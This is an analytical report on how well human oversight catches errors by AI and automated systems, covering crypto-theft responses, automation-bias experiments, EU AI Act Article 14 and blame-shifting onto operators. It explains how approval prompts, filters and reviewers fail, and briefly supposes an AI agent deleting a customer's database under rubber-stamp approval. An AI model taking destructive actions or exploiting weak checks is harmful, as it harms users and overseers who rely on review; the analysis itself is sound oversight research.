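People who act too late to stop one theft may still prevent another. Value the Markets' *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit* reports that, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, Kelp helped prevent a second theft, of $95 million, by quickly pausing its contracts. The thief also used stolen tokens as security to borrow about $236 million, and the lending service Aave later froze the affected markets. An automatic limit on new loans against those tokens could have reduced the borrowing before anyone understood what was happening.

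On both Sui and Arbitrum, people froze the money first and then let a wider group vote on where it should go. This order is sensible because voters can undo a mistaken freeze much more easily than a mistaken payment. A freeze can still harm an innocent owner, who might need the money to repay a loan. Greenfield wants emergency powers to have clear limits and expiry dates. A freeze could expire after a week unless voters extended it, which should usually be long enough, since Sui's vote took two days.

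## What the cases share and which designs fit which failures

People gave the final approval in both the Sui and Bybit cases, and neither group had a deadline. Sui's validators had already frozen the stolen money when they voted on what to do with it, and they could consult a public record of the theft, but Bybit's signers couldn't read what they were signing. The table compares the nine cases on whether people could tell what they were approving and on four other conditions that affect how useful a person's check can be.

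| Case | What the person could see | Time they had | Did they know something the machine didn't? | Did they learn of their mistakes? | Could anyone undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers with coding assistants | All the code | About two hours a task | Yes, the unwritten history of their projects | Faults in code, often; their own slowdown, no | Usually |
| Pooled experiments | The case and the AI's answer | Mostly short sessions | Varied by task | Only in some | Little was at stake |
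| Breast screening | The X-ray and a risk score, then the AI's marks | No fixed limit, but thousands of readings a year | Possibly the patient's history | Yes, for women they recalled | A false alarm, yes; a missed cancer, only if found in time |
| Colonoscopy | Live video, with or without marks | The length of the procedure | Yes, where the camera had not yet looked | Rarely, for a missed growth | At a later examination, if in time |
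| Contract audits | All the code | Days or weeks | Yes, what the developers intended | Only if someone later found the bug | Before launch, yes; afterwards, often not |
| Exchange thefts | Bybit: a false page and unreadable data. Binance: an alert | Bybit: no deadline. Binance: about 20 minutes for most of the money | Bybit: yes, the transfer they meant to make | Yes, once the money had gone | Only in part |
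| AI agents' requests | A readable command | Seconds, in the middle of other work | Yes, what they wanted done | Only if they noticed the damage | Usually |
| Blockchain grants | Two projects, sometimes with an AI's choice | No short deadline | Sometimes, such as planned work | No, nobody had a right answer | Until the money went out |
| Disputes and emergency stops | Mostly public records | Two hours to several days | Sometimes | Sometimes, through public criticism | While the money was within reach |

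None of these conditions is enough by itself. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read every command, yet most of them approved a dangerous one. To prevent a mistake, a person has to get through several steps:

chance of stopping a mistake = chance they can see it × chance they look × chance they recognise it × chance they act in time

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps went well. If all four are 90%, the person stops about 66% of mistakes. If one falls to 10%, the person stops about 7%, and making the other three perfect would raise that only to 10%. Training Bybit's signers to concentrate would therefore have done little, because they couldn't see the fraud, and clearer commands would do little for a programmer who has stopped reading them.

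Feedback helps people recognise mistakes, but few people in these cases got much of it. Planting errors to test reviewers, as suggested earlier, could provide some feedback if reviewers were told afterwards which errors they had missed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar proposal for "reliance drills", which would check whether employees have become too dependent on an AI system.

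### A design for each failure

| What goes wrong | Design that answers it | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's answer first and searches less | They record their own judgement before seeing it | They cling to a wrong first answer, or drop a right one |
| The person gets too many requests to read | Escalation of the few that are risky or unusual | The filter is confident about a harmful request and lets it through |
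| The person can't read the content, or someone has falsified it | A readable display on separate equipment | The person doesn't read it, or the description is wrong |
| The person's skill fades | Regular practice and tests without the AI | Nobody yet knows how much practice is enough |
| The harm happens before anyone can react | A delay before the action, or an automatic stop | Nobody looks during the delay, or the rule doesn't cover the route the money takes |

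These designs affect one another. Someone with 200 requests a day can't form an independent judgement on each, but could do so for the ten that a good filter lets through. But the filter also removes the ordinary cases from which people learn what normal looks like, so their unaided practice should include some of them. A delay is useless if nobody can understand the pending action, as Compound's members discovered when a faulty update sat in public view for the full waiting period.

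Whether a person can help at all depends on the clock:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is final

Suppose a team needs 30 minutes to detect and stop a theft, and the thief needs 20 minutes to complete it. Faster alerts might save the team five minutes, which isn't enough. If the dangerous action were a planned change to a contract, a two-day timelock would give the team plenty of time. Customers' withdrawals can't wait that long, so they need an automatic limit instead.

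### Thinking before the answer appears

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI output one should have rejected, or leaving a decision to an AI that shouldn't make it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most attempts to reduce it either make people weigh the evidence themselves or help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues ran an influential early test of ways to make people think about an AI's suggestions. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. These three obstacles, called *cognitive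 forcing functions*, worked about equally well.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Having to think first more than tripled the share of correct picks when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. It did not clearly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people picked correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% if they had to think first. Thinking first therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five points when the AI was right. At these rates, it would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

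The design therefore suits work where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting its errors does much more harm than rejecting its correct answers. It suits a very accurate AI less well. The kidney specialists described earlier answered first and resisted GPT-5's errors, but they often kept their own wrong answers when the model was right.

Later researchers have tried the idea on longer AI output, with less success. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. After a first look, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

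According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But people who answered them did significantly better only than the "what if" group, not than people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for the participants' traits and the tasks, they had *lower* odds of judging the work correctly than people who got no questions. So there is little reason yet to add such questions to the plans that coding agents show their users. Timing may be part of the problem, because the questions appeared only after participants had seen and rated the AI's work. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although that group over-relied on the AI the most, so a company can't choose between such designs by asking users which they prefer.

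*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) uses a mathematical model, rather than an experiment, to compare ways of ordering work that produces a list, such as an audit. Siddique estimates that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards will spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it, which leaves little for finding hazards it omits. In the model, engineers who make their own list first avoid this problem, but may still discard a hazard because the AI didn't mention it. If the engineers and the AI work separately until both have finished, the AI can't influence what the engineers look for or keep. A simpler safeguard might be to require a written reason before anyone deletes an item from the engineers' list.

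Recording a first judgement also makes over-reliance measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in pathology in which participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, with and without an AI's prediction. The researchers counted automation bias only when someone's own estimate had been on the right side of a 25% threshold and both the AI and the person's assisted estimate were on the wrong side. They also calculated how far people moved:

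reliance = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's prediction)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the AI's prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 50%. A hospital that had its doctors answer before seeing the AI's prediction could calculate this from its ordinary records. It would still need the true answers to tell whether moving towards the AI had improved the estimates.

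### When disagreeing takes more work

A form that requires an explanation to refuse but only one click to approve gives people a reason to approve. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

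People who had to enter a correction marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence of automation bias, but don't mention that overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% when people had to supply corrections and 66% when they didn't, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for who the participants were and how long they took. The extra work also discouraged people from rejecting correct figures.

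Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are. Four of the seven figures in the part of the test that counted were wrong. With a much more accurate AI, discouraging careless refusals could improve accuracy. But an agent's permission prompts are meant to catch rare, serious mistakes, so making refusal easy makes more sense there. Polymarket's bond makes objecting harder, and probably deters some justified disputes as well as frivolous ones.

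Attitudes to AI predicted the results better than age or sex did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures, so an employer who picked sceptics to review a highly accurate system might get worse results.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Many may have thought they had no chance of winning it, or they may already have been trying. A bonus also can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

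### When explanations help and when they mislead

An AI's explanation can make its mistakes easier to find, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Vasconcelos (2022) argues in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much they could earn.

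In its simplest form, the argument is that someone will check an answer if

chance the AI is wrong × what the person gains by catching it > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in ten and the person gains $20 by catching an error. A check is worth $2 to them on average, so they will skip one that takes $3 worth of effort. If an explanation cuts the effort to $1, they will check. But if the AI improves until it is wrong only one time in 50, a check is worth 40 cents, and they will skip even the easier one. People may therefore have good reason to check better systems less. The employer may still want them to check, because an error that costs the reviewer $20 might cost the firm $20,000.

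Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than redoing the work and the person has a reason to check. For example, following a marked route through a maze is quicker than finding one. A machine-checked proof reduces the person's effort further because a computer does most of the checking.

Explanations are likely to increase over-reliance when they are pleasant to read and hard to check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which people who read long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. Citations can have the same effect, as they seemed to in the dermatology trial described earlier. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust in the AI is low, so that they help users accept good advice without encouraging people who already accept too much. Such a system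 has to judge the user's trust correctly, and a user may have a good reason to distrust the AI.

Buçinca's experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because everyone who saw a suggestion could also see an explanation. The suggestion alone could have caused the drop from 49% to 8%.

Much of this research also used people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under these conditions found much less of it. Better motivation probably explains some of the difference. But expertise is not reliable protection, since wrong suggestions badly affected the radiologists who read mammograms, even though the task was familiar to them.

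### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for what its AI Act calls *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

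- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had come out.

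Article 14 is strongest on seeing the problem, one of the steps in a successful check, because it requires that people be able to interpret the output and monitor the system. But a person can understand an output and still have no independent way to check it. The article doesn't require a separate source of information, which Bybit's signers lacked.

Article 14 does much less to make sure that people examine the cases themselves. It requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but people who know about the bias can still be swayed by it. The article doesn't require people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer or limit how many cases they review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may meet the awareness duty by just notifying people that the bias exists. They also point out that the organisation using the system, rather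 than the provider, controls the workload, the training and much else that causes the bias. That organisation must assign people with the necessary competence, but Article 14 doesn't say how they should keep their skills.

A stop button helps only if someone can press it in time. It may work for a system that sorts job applications over several days, but not for one that makes an irreversible decision in a second. The requirement to make oversight proportionate to the risk could justify an automatic limit or a delay in the second case, though the article mentions neither.

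The most specific rule is that nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is better than requiring two signatures, but two people who compare the same poor photograph may still make the same mistake. The rule also has an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

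It is unclear how anyone will test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias is hard to prove because, for many decisions, nobody can establish the correct, unbiased outcome. They want the coming standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

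Testing with planted errors would avoid part of this difficulty because the tester knows the right answer. A standard could require a provider to show what share of planted errors trained staff catch at a realistic workload, and the organisation using the system to repeat the test regularly. If people caught 14%, as in Anthropic's experiment, it would be hard to call the oversight effective.

### Approval for bad systems, blame for the operator

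Weak oversight might be worse than none. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidelines, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable. A law in Washington State, for instance, lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if the results get "meaningful human review". If the review doesn't work, the agency can still use the system, but without the protection that was supposed to justify its use.

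The evidence has become more mixed since Green wrote. Reviewers usually fail to improve on an AI that outperforms them, but radiologists in Sweden found more cancers with AI than pairs of radiologists did without it. The Swedish results came from one way of organising the work, which supports Green's view that oversight needs evidence before anyone relies on it. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to establish. Policy documents can show that governments permit algorithms on condition that a person reviews the results, but not that agencies would otherwise have rejected the algorithms.

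Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval. This would move the main human judgement from individual decisions to the choice of system, where people have more time and can study overall error rates. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. The process would be slow, and an approval could become outdated when the model changes.

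*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) focuses more on what happens after an accident. It compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on a nearby person who had little control.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters. News reports still blamed "human error", and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough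 to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

A few famous accidents can show how blame shifts but not how often. The operators also made real mistakes, so the question is how much blame they deserved. Still, approval prompts could easily shift blame to users in the same way. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the log will record that a user approved the command, but not that it was the 60th request of the afternoon or that most people in a test approved similar commands. Fair investigators would ask how likely a reasonable person was to catch the mistake under those conditions and, if it was unlikely, would look at whoever chose the conditions.

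### Why name a person at all

Some people would want a human decision-maker even if the machine were more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14 may reflect such a choice, since it warns against accepting AI output too readily but doesn't mention rejecting it too often. On this reading, the law puts human autonomy first, even if that means accepting some human error. Despite his criticism, Green also acknowledges an argument that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context.

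A named person can do things that an accuracy score doesn't measure, even if they are no more accurate than the machine. They can listen to someone whose situation doesn't fit the form, give reasons for a decision, reconsider it, and refuse to apply a rule that has become unjust. If a court or an employer can hold them to account, they have a reason to take care, and the person affected knows whom to challenge.

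A named decision-maker needs real power. Someone who can't see the evidence, has no time to consider it or faces punishment for disagreeing cannot offer a fair hearing or honest reasons. Naming that person creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The argument for a named decision-maker therefore answers Elish only if the person's responsibility matches what they control.

The person also doesn't have to approve every case. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to assess 1,000 claims a day. An official who spent 20 seconds on each would need more than five hours and probably catch few errors. The office could instead name one official who answers for the system's error rate and can suspend it, and another who hears appeals with the full file and the power to reverse a decision. If 20 people appeal each day, the second official has about 20 minutes for each. But appeals protect only the people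 who make them, and a claimant who is ill or doesn't know a machine made the decision may never appeal. So the office would also need to tell people how it reached each decision and have someone review a random sample of unchallenged refusals.
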